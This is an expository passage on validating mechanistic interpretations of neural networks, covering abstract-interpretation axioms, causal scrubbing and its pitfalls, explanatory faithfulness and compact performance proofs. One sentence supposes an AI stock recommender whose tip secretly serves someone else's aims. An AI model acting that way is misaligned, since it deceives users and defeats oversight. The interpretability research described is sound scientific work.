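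A hybrid needs a way to pass values between its two halves, because the network uses lists of numbers and the explanation uses values such as "equal" and "different". One solution comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs.

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. It replaces a program's exact values with rougher ones, so an analyst can learn something about all possible runs without computing each one. Researchers who take the logical view use it to compute guarantees about a network's decisions.

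Suppose we only want the sign of −17 × 23 × −4. We can replace the three numbers with "negative", "positive" and "negative", then use the rule that like signs give a positive product and unlike signs a negative one. This gives the answer "positive" without calculating the product, 1,564.

This calculation relies on an abstraction map, $\alpha$, which converts each number into its sign. A concretisation map, $\gamma$, goes the other way and converts a sign into the set of numbers that have it, so $\gamma(\text{negative})$ is all the numbers below zero. If $\otimes$ is the rule for multiplying signs, the abstract calculation tracks the real one when

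$$\alpha(x\times y)=\alpha(x)\otimes\alpha(y)$$

Multiplication meets this condition for all numbers, but addition does not. The sum of 5 and −3 is positive and the sum of 3 and −5 is negative, so the signs of two numbers don't always determine the sign of their sum. Program analysts deal with this by adding the value "unknown", whose concretisation is all numbers. They require only that the true result be among the numbers the abstract answer represents, so the analysis may become less precise but is never wrong.

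*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) adapts these ideas to neural networks. It allows errors but requires measuring how often they happen. Its $\gamma$ also returns one representative instead of a set, because the next layer of a network can only compute on actual numbers. In the example, $\gamma$ might return −1 for "negative". Replacing −17 with −1 changes the product from 1,564 to 92, but its sign stays the same.

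### The four axioms

Suppose we split a network $t$ into steps, such as its layers, and the explanation into the same number of steps. Let $T_i(x)$ be the network's state after its first $i$ steps on the input $x$, and let $R_i$ be the rest of the network, which turns that state into the output. Let $h_i$ be step $i$ of the explanation, and let $H_i$ be the explanation's first $i$ steps run in order. Each step has its own conversion maps, $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$, and $\alpha_0$ converts the input.

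Palumbo and colleagues' axioms must hold at every step, with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

1. Prefix equivalence. Run the network and the explanation separately for $i$ steps. The network's state, once converted, must equal the explanation's state.

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(T_i(x))=H_i(\alpha_0(x))\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

2. Component equivalence. Run the network for $i-1$ steps, convert its state, and use the explanation for step $i$ only. The result must equal the network's own converted state after step $i$.

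$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(T_i(x))=h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

3. Prefix replaceability. Run the explanation for the first $i$ steps, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. The output must be the network's usual output.

$$\Pr\big[t(x)=R_i(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_0(x))))\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

4. Component replaceability. Use the explanation for step $i$ only, and the network for everything before and after it. Again the output must be the usual one.

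$$\Pr\big[t(x)=R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))\big]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

The four-input network from the earlier sections passes all four on inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer is step one, and everything after it is step two. Let $\gamma_1$ return the activations 0, 0 for an equal pair and 1, 0 for a pair that differs. On the input 0, 1, 1, 1, the first layer's activations are 0, 1, 0, 0, which the explanation describes as "different, equal". $\gamma_1$ converts this description back to 1, 0, 0, 0. The first two neurons now have the wrong values, but the output is still 0.01.

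The prefix axioms are needed because small errors in individual steps can add up. For example, an explanation might have 50 steps, each wrong on 2% of inputs. If the errors are independent, all 50 steps are right on only 36% of inputs. If they fall on different inputs, there may be no input on which every step is right. Palumbo and colleagues prove that component equivalence with error $\epsilon$ guarantees prefix equivalence at step $i$ only with error $i\epsilon$, which is uninformative once $i\epsilon$ reaches 1. They could derive a similar bound for replaceability only by assuming that every step of the network is reversible and that $\gamma$ exactly undoes $\alpha$.

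They also sketch two more demanding axioms but leave them for future work. Both involve compiling the explanation into a network. The weaker axiom requires the compiled network to have the same architecture as the original, and the stronger one also requires the same weights.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) they had trained on a problem called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

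They concluded that it works in three steps:

1. The first of its two blocks parses the formula. It gathers each clause into a single position, that of the clause's second variable.
2. The hidden layer of the second block tries out assignments. Five variables can be true or false in 32 ways, few enough to check them all. Only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the answer, and each responds to formulas that particular assignments make true.
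3. The output layer answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is active enough.

Each neuron has two descriptions. The simple one is a list of assignments, and it predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them makes the formula true. The other is a small decision tree, in which an assignment can also count against activity. For neuron 10, the simple description lists three assignments, while the decision tree uses only one, with $x_0$ true and the rest false.

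To test the parser, they computed a standard activation pattern for every possible clause. $\alpha_1$ finds the standard pattern closest to what the network has stored at each clause's position, and $\gamma_1$ puts the standard patterns back into the network. For the second step, $\alpha_2$ counts a neuron as active if its activation is above 0.5, and $\gamma_2$ sets active neurons to 2 and the others to 0. The error rates below are upper limits at 95% confidence.

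| Step of the explanation | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Try assignments (decision trees) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Try assignments (simple lists) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Give the answer (after decision trees) | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
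| Give the answer (after simple lists) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The parser's 0.004% corresponds to no errors on the test formulas if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" count as the same clause. If order matters, the error rate is 85%. Ignoring order is reasonable because the network's later steps hardly depend on it, but the difference shows how much a score can depend on what counts as equal.

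For the second step, the simple lists get the state of the 34 neurons wrong on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the decision trees. But when the descriptions replace the neurons, the lists change the final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. Someone who looked only at outputs would therefore choose the lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately. This is a good reason to have the equivalence axioms as well as the replaceability axioms.

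The low replaceability errors also depend on a generous choice of $\gamma_2$. Without the boost to 2, the hybrid's answer differs from the network's on about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists. In the real network, a single neuron often isn't active enough to decide the answer, so several moderately active neurons may have to add up. The rule "satisfiable if any neuron is active" simplifies that sum, and the boost makes up for the difference.

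Palumbo and colleagues also deliberately damaged the explanation by replacing each clause from the parser with a random clause 1% of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this raised the parser's equivalence error to about 9.5%. The component scores for the later steps stayed the same because those tests always start from the network's own, undamaged state, so they can't measure how far the damage spreads or how much of it fades. The prefix scores did change, and the prefix equivalence error at the final step rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Most of the parser's errors had disappeared by then, since a wrong clause often leaves the answer unchanged.

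### Modular addition

The second case study returns to the network that learned clock arithmetic with waves. Neel Nanda and colleagues had trained one to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after division by 113. In 2023 they proposed the following explanation:

1. The network represents $a$ and $b$ by their sines and cosines at five frequencies $w_k=2\pi k/113$.
2. It combines these, using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$.
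3. For every possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and adds up the five results. Each cosine is 1 when $c$ is correct, so the network picks the $c$ with the largest total.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the original evidence resembled the two component axioms, and nobody had checked the prefix axioms. They did so, using linear maps learned from data for $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The first two steps produce continuous numbers, which almost never match exactly, so they rounded the first step's numbers to three decimal places. For the second step, they counted two states as equal if both had the same effect on everything downstream.

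With these choices the explanation made no errors on the test set, which puts the upper limit on its error rate at 0.03%. But rounding the second step's numbers to one decimal place instead gave an equivalence error of 100%. So the network's numbers at that step differ from the explanation's in ways that don't affect the answer. Counting states as equal when they have the same effects makes the equivalence test much more like a test of outputs, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the test can show about the network's internal behaviour.

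Both of the networks that Palumbo and colleagues analyze run as a chain of steps, but circuits in language models branch, and two branches may carry copies of the same information. If the explanation gets one copy wrong, the other can hide the mistake. The remedy is to replace several parts at once, but their preliminary axiom for this takes too much computation to check. They also did not fully evaluate the well-known circuit for identifying indirect objects, because the published explanation leaves out details that a replacement would need, such as how the model combines the results of attention heads that do the same job.

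### Causal scrubbing

A researcher can also run replacement tests without converting any values, by swapping in activations that the network itself produces on other inputs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from an AI safety laboratory, turned this idea into a general algorithm:

1. Write the network and the explanation as graphs, in which nodes are computations and arrows show which results feed into which. Match each node of the explanation to a node of the network.
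2. Pick a random reference input. Starting at the output and working backwards, give each matched node its own replacement input, chosen at random from those on which the explanation's node has the same value as on the reference.
3. For parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant, take activations from any random input.
4. Compute the output from this mixture. Repeat for many reference inputs and measure how much of the network's performance is left.

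The three-step explanation of our small network describes the first pair of the reference input 1, 0, 1, 1 as different and the second as equal. The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ can therefore take their values from any input whose first pair differs, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ can take theirs from any input whose second pair is equal, such as 1, 1, 0, 0. With these replacements, the first layer changes from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 0, and the output stays at 0.01.

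Many earlier experiments set supposedly irrelevant activations to zero or their average. Redwood Research objects that this puts the network in states it does not normally reach, so performance can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. An activation from a random input also carries no information about the current input, but it is a normal value for that part of the network.

Redwood tested the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In their explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They also added details about where these heads get their information. The scrubbed network kept 88% of its performance with the details for the first two heads, 84% with those for the third, and 72% with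 both sets, on a scale where shuffled labels score 0%. More detailed explanations permit more swaps, and a single run testing the most detailed one could mix activations from 51 inputs.

Redwood also used the method to improve an explanation of induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B ... A". Under the standard account of these heads, the model kept only 35% of its performance on suitable text. When Redwood revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to allow some further routes for information, the figure rose to 86%.

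It is hard to say whether 72% or 86% is good. A few months later, one of the method's developers wrote that they no longer thought they knew how to interpret such numbers. The developer suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. The low scores helped persuade the team to give up this line of research.

An explanation can also score high without explaining anything. One in which every activation depends on every detail of the input permits no swaps, so it keeps 100% of the performance. Scores can only be compared between explanations that are about equally specific.

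### Errors that cancel

Scrubbing can also give a perfect score to an explanation that is specific and false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) gives a simple example. The task is to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The "network" computes the correct sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false explanation claims that the network ignores the last number.

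If that were true, swapping the last number for one from another list would make no difference. In half of the swaps, the number stays the same and the error is still 2. In a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the added 2 and reduces the error to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error grows to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false explanation appears to preserve all of the network's performance.

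Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the error on each input, where the 0s and 4s are obvious. They expect cancellation mostly in networks that do badly at their task, because swaps cannot reduce the error of a network that makes no errors. Another remedy is to search for the most damaging swaps that the explanation permits. If every list gets 1 as its last number, the average error rises from 2 to 3 and the explanation fails. Redwood had already proposed a similar adversarial test, in which an opponent adds detail to an explanation wherever that lowers its score most.

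In the discussion of this example, a developer of the method replies with the more basic point that false hypotheses can make true predictions. Scrubbing tests one demanding prediction of an explanation. Failure is strong evidence against the explanation, but success means only that it has survived one test.

Looking at individual errors does not help distinguish two explanations that group inputs in the same way. Suppose a network computes $1/x_0$ at some point and the explanation has $x_0$ there instead. Two inputs agree on $x_0$ exactly when they agree on $1/x_0$, so an explanation with either value permits the same swaps and gets the same score. Interchange intervention accuracy cannot distinguish them either. Palumbo and colleagues point out that their axioms can if $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have to be linear, since no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve $1/x$.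 If the maps can be anything, $\alpha$ can compute the reciprocal, and the axioms cannot distinguish the explanations.

### How replacement relates to causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues count causal scrubbing among the methods that causal abstraction unifies. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both swap activations between inputs. An interchange intervention can change a value from "equal" to "different", and the high-level model must then predict the new output. Scrubbing, by contrast, uses only swaps that should leave the explanation's values, and therefore the network's behaviour, unchanged.

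Because of differences like this, neither test is always stricter than the other. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each approach it studies accepts some explanations that another rejects. Interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs one at a time, so in the sum example it would reject the explanation that scrubbing accepts.

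Abstract interpretation also overlaps with causal abstraction. Its map $\alpha$ serves the same purpose as the map $\tau$ from network states to high-level states, but causal abstraction has no separate counterpart to $\gamma$. Palumbo and colleagues report that Geiger and colleagues suggest using the inverse of the abstraction map as $\gamma$. But when many network states correspond to one high-level state, the inverse gives a set of states, and running a network on a whole set at once may not be feasible.

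Choosing one representative makes the test practical but also easier to pass. In the 2-SAT network, activations of 0.5 and 2 both stand for "active", but setting neurons to 0.5 changes many more answers than setting them to 2. Constructive abstraction would require both values to have the same effect if the domain includes them, but the replaceability axioms apply only to the value that $\gamma$ returns.

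## The internal-mechanism view: an explanation must match the network's own steps

The causal and replacement views test a proposed explanation by experiment. The internal-mechanism view starts from a claim about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version in which a network that has learned to handle new inputs already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. Researchers have to extract it, and their explanation is valid to the extent that it matches the network's.

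Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Explanatory View and contrast it with treating a network as an oracle, which makes predictions without reasons. Suppose an AI system recommends a stock. An investor who knows only that its past tips did well cannot tell whether this tip serves someone else's aims. If the investor also knew which facts about the company had produced the tip, they could check those facts.

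### Why a network might contain an explanation

The argument starts from generalisation. A network can memorise random data, but memorising does not help it with new inputs. To do well on those, it has to learn regularities in its training data, which come from regularities in the world. For example, one network that learned to label photographs developed internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies and used them to recognise cars, although nobody had specified that it should detect these parts.

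Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term ur-explanation for the ideal account of a network's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structure it learned. An ur-explanation consists of computations over representations. They take their tests for a representation from Jacqueline Harding, and the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the four-input network pass all of them for the property "the first pair differs":

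- Information: the property can be read off the activations.
- Use: the network relies on them. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, setting both neurons to 0 changes the output from 0.01, which means "different relations", to 0, which means "same relation".
- Misrepresentation: they can be wrong. an interchange intervention can make the network treat an equal first pair as different.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trained networks really contain such things by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this reasoning to networks, whose success in predicting new data would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing inside them corresponded to the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks, arguing that an explanation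 is probably close to the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the activations at every layer and those activations are representations. They also make the much stronger claim that the ur-explanation is unique.

The first application gives researchers a reason to look for structure inside a network, but no assurance that they will find a tidy algorithm. Good predictions show that a network has found some regularity, but it could be a shortcut. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they also note that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy could fit the observed motions of the planets.

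### The definition of explanatory faithfulness

Nobody has a copy of the ur-explanation to compare with, so the working definition uses activations. Let $x_i$ be the network's activations at layer $i$, and let $s_i$ be the values that the explanation gives for that layer. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a data distribution $D$ to the extent that

$$s_i\approx x_i\quad\text{at every layer } i,\text{ for inputs drawn from } D$$

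Faithfulness is a matter of degree and can vary with the inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the account of modular addition in terms of waves as quite faithful. They add that some other published explanations match the network less closely layer by layer, and that substituting them for part of the network's computation noticeably changes its performance.

### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

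Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions that an explanation has to meet to count as mechanistic at all.

An explanation must be model-level, meaning that it explains the neural network and not the system around it. A language model only assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A chatbot is a larger system that picks tokens and may search the web or call other models. Tracing a high probability to particular attention heads meets this condition, but explaining a chatbot's answer by the reasoning it wrote beforehand does not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the condition reflects how the field happened to develop. They also expect that model-level explanations will not be enough for some systems, such as groups of interacting agents.

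An explanation must be ontic, which means that the things it mentions are real. "The pen fell because the aether pushed the bottle into it" is not ontic, because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a theory that explains a type of delayed generalisation in networks by the "efficiency" of competing circuits. They class it as non-ontic because efficiency is a hypothesised measure and not a part of the network.

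The causal-mechanistic condition requires an explanation to give an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" fails because it mentions real things but gives no steps. "The heart exists to pump blood" fails because it gives only a purpose, but a description of how the chambers, valves and muscles move the blood would pass. For the four-input network, the account with $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$ passes, but "it reports whether two pairs show the same relation" does not.

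Finally, an explanation must be falsifiable. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" is not, because it fits any weather. The Greek story that winter comes once a year because Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld is falsifiable. It implies that winter comes to Athens and Australia at the same time, which is false. Some methods for explaining networks resemble the Zeus story. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that certain methods produce the same explanation even after someone replaces the network's weights with random ones, which means those explanations don't describe what the network learned.

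Even a complete record of every calculation in a run meets all four of these conditions, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept it as a valid explanation. They say it is not a good one, mainly because it compresses nothing.

### Compression, and what a zip file lacks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a compression account of understanding, in which a good description lets a person reproduce past observations or predict new ones. A zip file of a pendulum's positions over one hour lets us recover only those positions, whereas the equation of motion also lets us predict the positions in the next hour.

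A zip file is also hard to use in parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a good explanation should be locally decodable, meaning that a person can look up one part without unpacking the rest.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a paper with Ayonrinde among its authors, express the difference as a sum of two costs:

$$L=L^{\mathrm{rep}}+L^{\mathrm{int}}$$

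$L^{\mathrm{rep}}$ is the length of a description of the network's parts and how they connect. $L^{\mathrm{int}}$ measures how hard it is to relate those parts to concepts a person has. Compression improves an explanation only if it reduces $L^{\mathrm{rep}}$ by at least as much as it raises $L^{\mathrm{int}}$. Zipping the weights would reduce $L^{\mathrm{rep}}$ but greatly increase $L^{\mathrm{int}}$. Only $L^{\mathrm{rep}}$ is easy to measure, because $L^{\mathrm{int}}$ depends on who is reading.

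*The Limits of AI Explainability*, a 2025 paper on algorithmic information, proves that an error-free explanation of a network is at least as complex as the shortest program that computes the same function. That program may be much shorter than the file of weights, since weights can be redundant. But any explanation simpler than that program will be wrong on some inputs, so a theory that requires short explanations must allow some error.

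### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

An explanation that perfectly matched the network's steps would be of little use if nobody could follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture on which they think the whole field depends. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence like a neural network, provided that the intelligence belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only "most important behaviour". People may need time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The principle requires networks to use concepts that humans could learn, though not necessarily ones that humans already have.

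If the weak form is false, networks rely heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect the network's behaviour but cannot be conveyed to a person by any explanation. Mechanistic research would then face obstacles that better methods could not remove, and people who pursue it for safety should consider other approaches. Machines would also make discoveries that humans could not understand. If the strong form is true, people can in principle learn anything that such a network has learned.

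Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true, and they do not define "explanatory complexity class". They suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights, but this alone is a weak requirement. For a network with $n$ weights, an explanation of length $n/\log_2 n$ would meet it, yet for a trillion weights that length is about 25 billion.

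The most encouraging evidence comes from chess, where Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the concepts as "alien, but learnable". However, Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts they could teach, so their success does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts cannot be taught.

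On the other side, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a model with terabytes of weights is unlikely to fit into the paragraph or so that a person can hold in mind. This is a good argument against a short summary of a whole model, but a weaker one against the principle itself, which allows people notes, tools and time. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a lower bound on length that tools cannot remove. If a model predicts its data perfectly, a complete and faithful explanation of it must be at least as long as the shortest program for the data's true probabilities. But the bound assumes perfect prediction and a complete explanation, while real language models predict imperfectly and the weak principle covers only most of their behaviour.

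Gauderis and colleagues propose gathering evidence on the principle by searching for compressed versions of a network under a scoring rule that favours structures people tend to understand, such as ones with few connections. If no such version exists, the principle fails for that network, but an unsuccessful search might only mean that the search was poor.

### Explanatory virtues

Researchers need grounds for choosing between competing valid explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* collects such grounds from four traditions and calls them explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Below, $E$ is the explanation and $x$ is the data.

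| Tradition | Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy | $E$ makes the observed data probable: $P(x\mid E)$ is high |
| | Precision | $E$ makes narrow predictions and so rules out a lot |
| | Prior | $E$ is plausible given what people already know |
| | Descriptiveness | $E$ fits each observation taken separately |
| | Co-explanation | $E$ accounts for observations together |
| | Power and unification | Like the previous two, but averaged over the data one could observe |
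| Thomas Kuhn | Consistency | $E$ does not contradict itself |
| | Simplicity | $E$ has few entities, a short description or a short program |
| | Fruitfulness | $E$ predicts data that its author had not seen |
| David Deutsch | Falsifiability | $E$ makes predictions that could fail |
| | Being hard to vary | Small changes to $E$ make it worse |
| Nomological | Lawfulness | $E$ appeals to general laws |

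Kuhn's list also includes accuracy and scope, which corresponds to unification. The nomological tradition is that of Hempel and Oppenheim.

Most of the virtues have formulas. Co-explanation, for instance, is

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\times\dots\times P(x_n\mid E)}$$

Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, and we observe both active. An explanation that treats them as independent gives this a probability of 1/4. An explanation that traces both to a single cause, so that they are always active together, gives it a probability of 1/2. The ratio in the formula is then 2, which gives one bit of co-explanation.

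An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local peak of $\log P(x\mid E)-k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity. The Demeter story is not at a peak, because we could drop the goddess and still predict one winter a year. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, has no part we could drop in this way. It also predicts that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues to assess four current methods. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats each group's typical member as a guide to the rest. It is simple and falsifiable but gives no causal steps. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. They do well on accuracy and fairly well on simplicity but are too easy to vary, since some features hardly affect the network's output and researchers can enlarge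 the dictionary without much justification. Circuits are falsifiable and accurate, but researchers usually study them one at a time, give no credit for parts that several circuits share, and have no laws about which circuits to expect. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about performance, do best overall.

These ratings are judgements on a three-level scale, not results of the formulas, but they help show what most methods neglect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that studying how and why mechanisms form during training could yield more general principles.

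### Is layer-by-layer matching too strict?

The main objection to the definition of explanatory faithfulness is that a good explanation leaves things out, and whatever it leaves out cannot match. In the four-input network, describing the first pair as "different" leaves open whether the activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 1, 0 or 0, 1. If we always write 1, 0, and do the same for the second pair, the first layer matches exactly on only 9 of the 16 binary inputs. The second layer matches on all 16, since $B_1$ and $B_2$ determine its values. The explanation therefore scores lower for omitting which item in a pair is larger, even though this doesn't affect the output and the explanation passes every interchange intervention.

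Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that the definition requires only a close match, and that how close depends on the purpose. They quote Dmitry's Koan, a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. If we compare only the sum $h_1+h_2$, the match is perfect. This reply works, but it needs a rule for choosing the measure, because almost any explanation would match under a loose enough measure. Comparing only the sum is justified here because the later layers use $h_1$ and $h_2$ only through their sum, so differences that leave the sum unchanged don't affect the network's output.

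Gauderis and colleagues give a different answer, which is that layers need not be the steps of a computation. An engineer can often spread one operation over several layers or squeeze several into one. They therefore require a match for each component $f$ that the explanation covers:

$$d(f,\hat f)\le\epsilon$$

Here $\hat f$ is the component as someone could reconstruct it from the explanation, $d$ measures the difference and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. They also allow researchers to divide the network into components differently first. In the four-input network, we can combine $h_1$, $h_2$ and their addition into one component that computes the size of the difference. We can then work out its exact output on binary inputs from "equal" and "different".

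Redrawing a network's components risks changing the steps being explained. The strict version requires the new components to preserve what each old one computed. For practical use, Gauderis and colleagues relax this and require only that the whole network's output approximately match the original's. Under that requirement alone, someone could redraw merge sort as bubble sort and then give an explanation that is faithful only to bubble sort.

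### Matching values without matching steps

The definition is also too loose. Researchers often replace a layer with a transcoder, a simpler substitute that learns to predict the layer's output from its input using a few active features. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) notes that checking every step limits how much the substitute's computation can differ from the original. For example, two sorting programs whose memory matched after every step would probably have to be the same program. But he built a case where a transcoder differs from the original within a single step. The original layer computes absolute values, and one input makes up about 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a special feature for that input, although the layer treats it like any other.

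*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure across layers, using a network with two layers and four inputs, $a$ to $d$. The first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second layer checks whether both are true. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, on this network. It reproduced the values at both layers on all 16 inputs, so it satisfies the definition perfectly. Yet it had learned a lookup table that maps the inputs directly to the final answer without using the intermediate results.

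We can see the difference by intervening on the network. If we erase the first layer's result for $a$ and $b$ on an input where both pairs differ, the network's answer changes from yes to no. The lookup table's answer stays the same because it depends only on the inputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also have a reply to this, because elsewhere their paper requires an explanation to match the network's causal structure at each stage, and the lookup table fails this requirement. Gauderis and colleagues similarly allow $d$ to cover both interventions and ordinary inputs. With that addition, the internal-mechanism view comes close to Lorenz and Tull's mechanism-level abstraction, and the formal definition in terms of activations is only part of the standard. One reader of the transcoder experiment questioned whether the extra demand matters, saying they care about a wrong mechanism only when it leads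 to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Even matching the values is still difficult for real language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced all the relevant activations in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstructions, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half the prompts.

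## The proof view: an explanation is as good as the guarantee it shortens

On the proof view, an explanation of a network is good if it shortens a proof about how well the network performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they turned explanations of small transformers into proofs that the transformers reach at least a certain accuracy. They graded each explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy and how little computation the proof needed. Anything an explanation leaves out counts as possible error in the proof, so gaps weaken the guarantee.

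### The verifier

Each proof has two parts. One is a program, the verifier, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, written once by hand, that this number is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the verifier on a particular network completes the proof for that network. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $E$ for the explanation and $A(\theta)$ for the true accuracy, the verifier $V$ must satisfy

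$$V(\theta,E)\le A(\theta)\quad\text{for every } E$$

This has to hold for false explanations too. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that otherwise an explanation could state a high accuracy and the verifier would repeat it. The verifier can use an explanation to decide what to check, but it cannot assume that any of the explanation is true.

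The first grade is tightness, the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. The second is compactness, the amount of computation it takes to run the verifier. Jason Gross said in a podcast interview that time spent studying the network does not count towards compactness (Filan 2025, *40*). He also thinks the two grades would be hard to cheat, so people could use them to judge explanations that an AI system wrote.

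Brute force, running the network on every input, gives a perfectly tight guarantee but takes the most computation. At the other extreme, a verifier can return 0 without running anything, since accuracy can't be below 0. A verifier can also run half the inputs and, if the network gets them all right, guarantee at least 50% accuracy. None of these methods requires understanding the network, so an explanation has to do better than they do.

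The four-input network from the earlier sections shows how that is possible. If each input is a whole number from 0 to 9, brute force takes 10,000 runs. According to the explanation, the output depends only on the sizes of the two differences. The weights show that the later layers use $h_1$ and $h_2$ only through their sum, and likewise $h_3$ and $h_4$. The verifier then checks that each sum equals the size of the corresponding difference, which takes 100 cases per pair, and checks the output for the 100 combinations of two sizes. These 300 partial runs still guarantee 100% accuracy.

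### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

An attention head gives each number a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from the numbers in those proportions. In these networks, the score depends almost entirely on the number's size. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, which multiplies the weight by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 41, 40, 7, then 41 gets about 77% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest.

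The output part of the head then copies the numbers that received the weight, raising the network's output for them. A direct path from the last number to the output bypasses the head but contributes little. The order of the numbers hardly matters either, since removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### How understanding shortens the proof

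Let $v$ be the number of possible values (64), $k$ the length of the list (4) and $d$ the width of the network (32). The computation needed for brute force grows as $v^{k+1}kd$, so each extra number in the list multiplies it by more than 64.

The first reduction in computation uses only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. For the list 12, 41, 30, 7, the verifier substitutes simpler lists, such as 12, 41, 12, 7 and 30, 41, 30, 7, that keep the largest and last numbers and fill the other places with copies of one value from the list. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this type is right on all the simpler lists, it is right on the original. The verifier therefore needs to consider only combinations of three values, assuming the worst possible order, however long the list is. This reduces the computation to $v^3k^2$.

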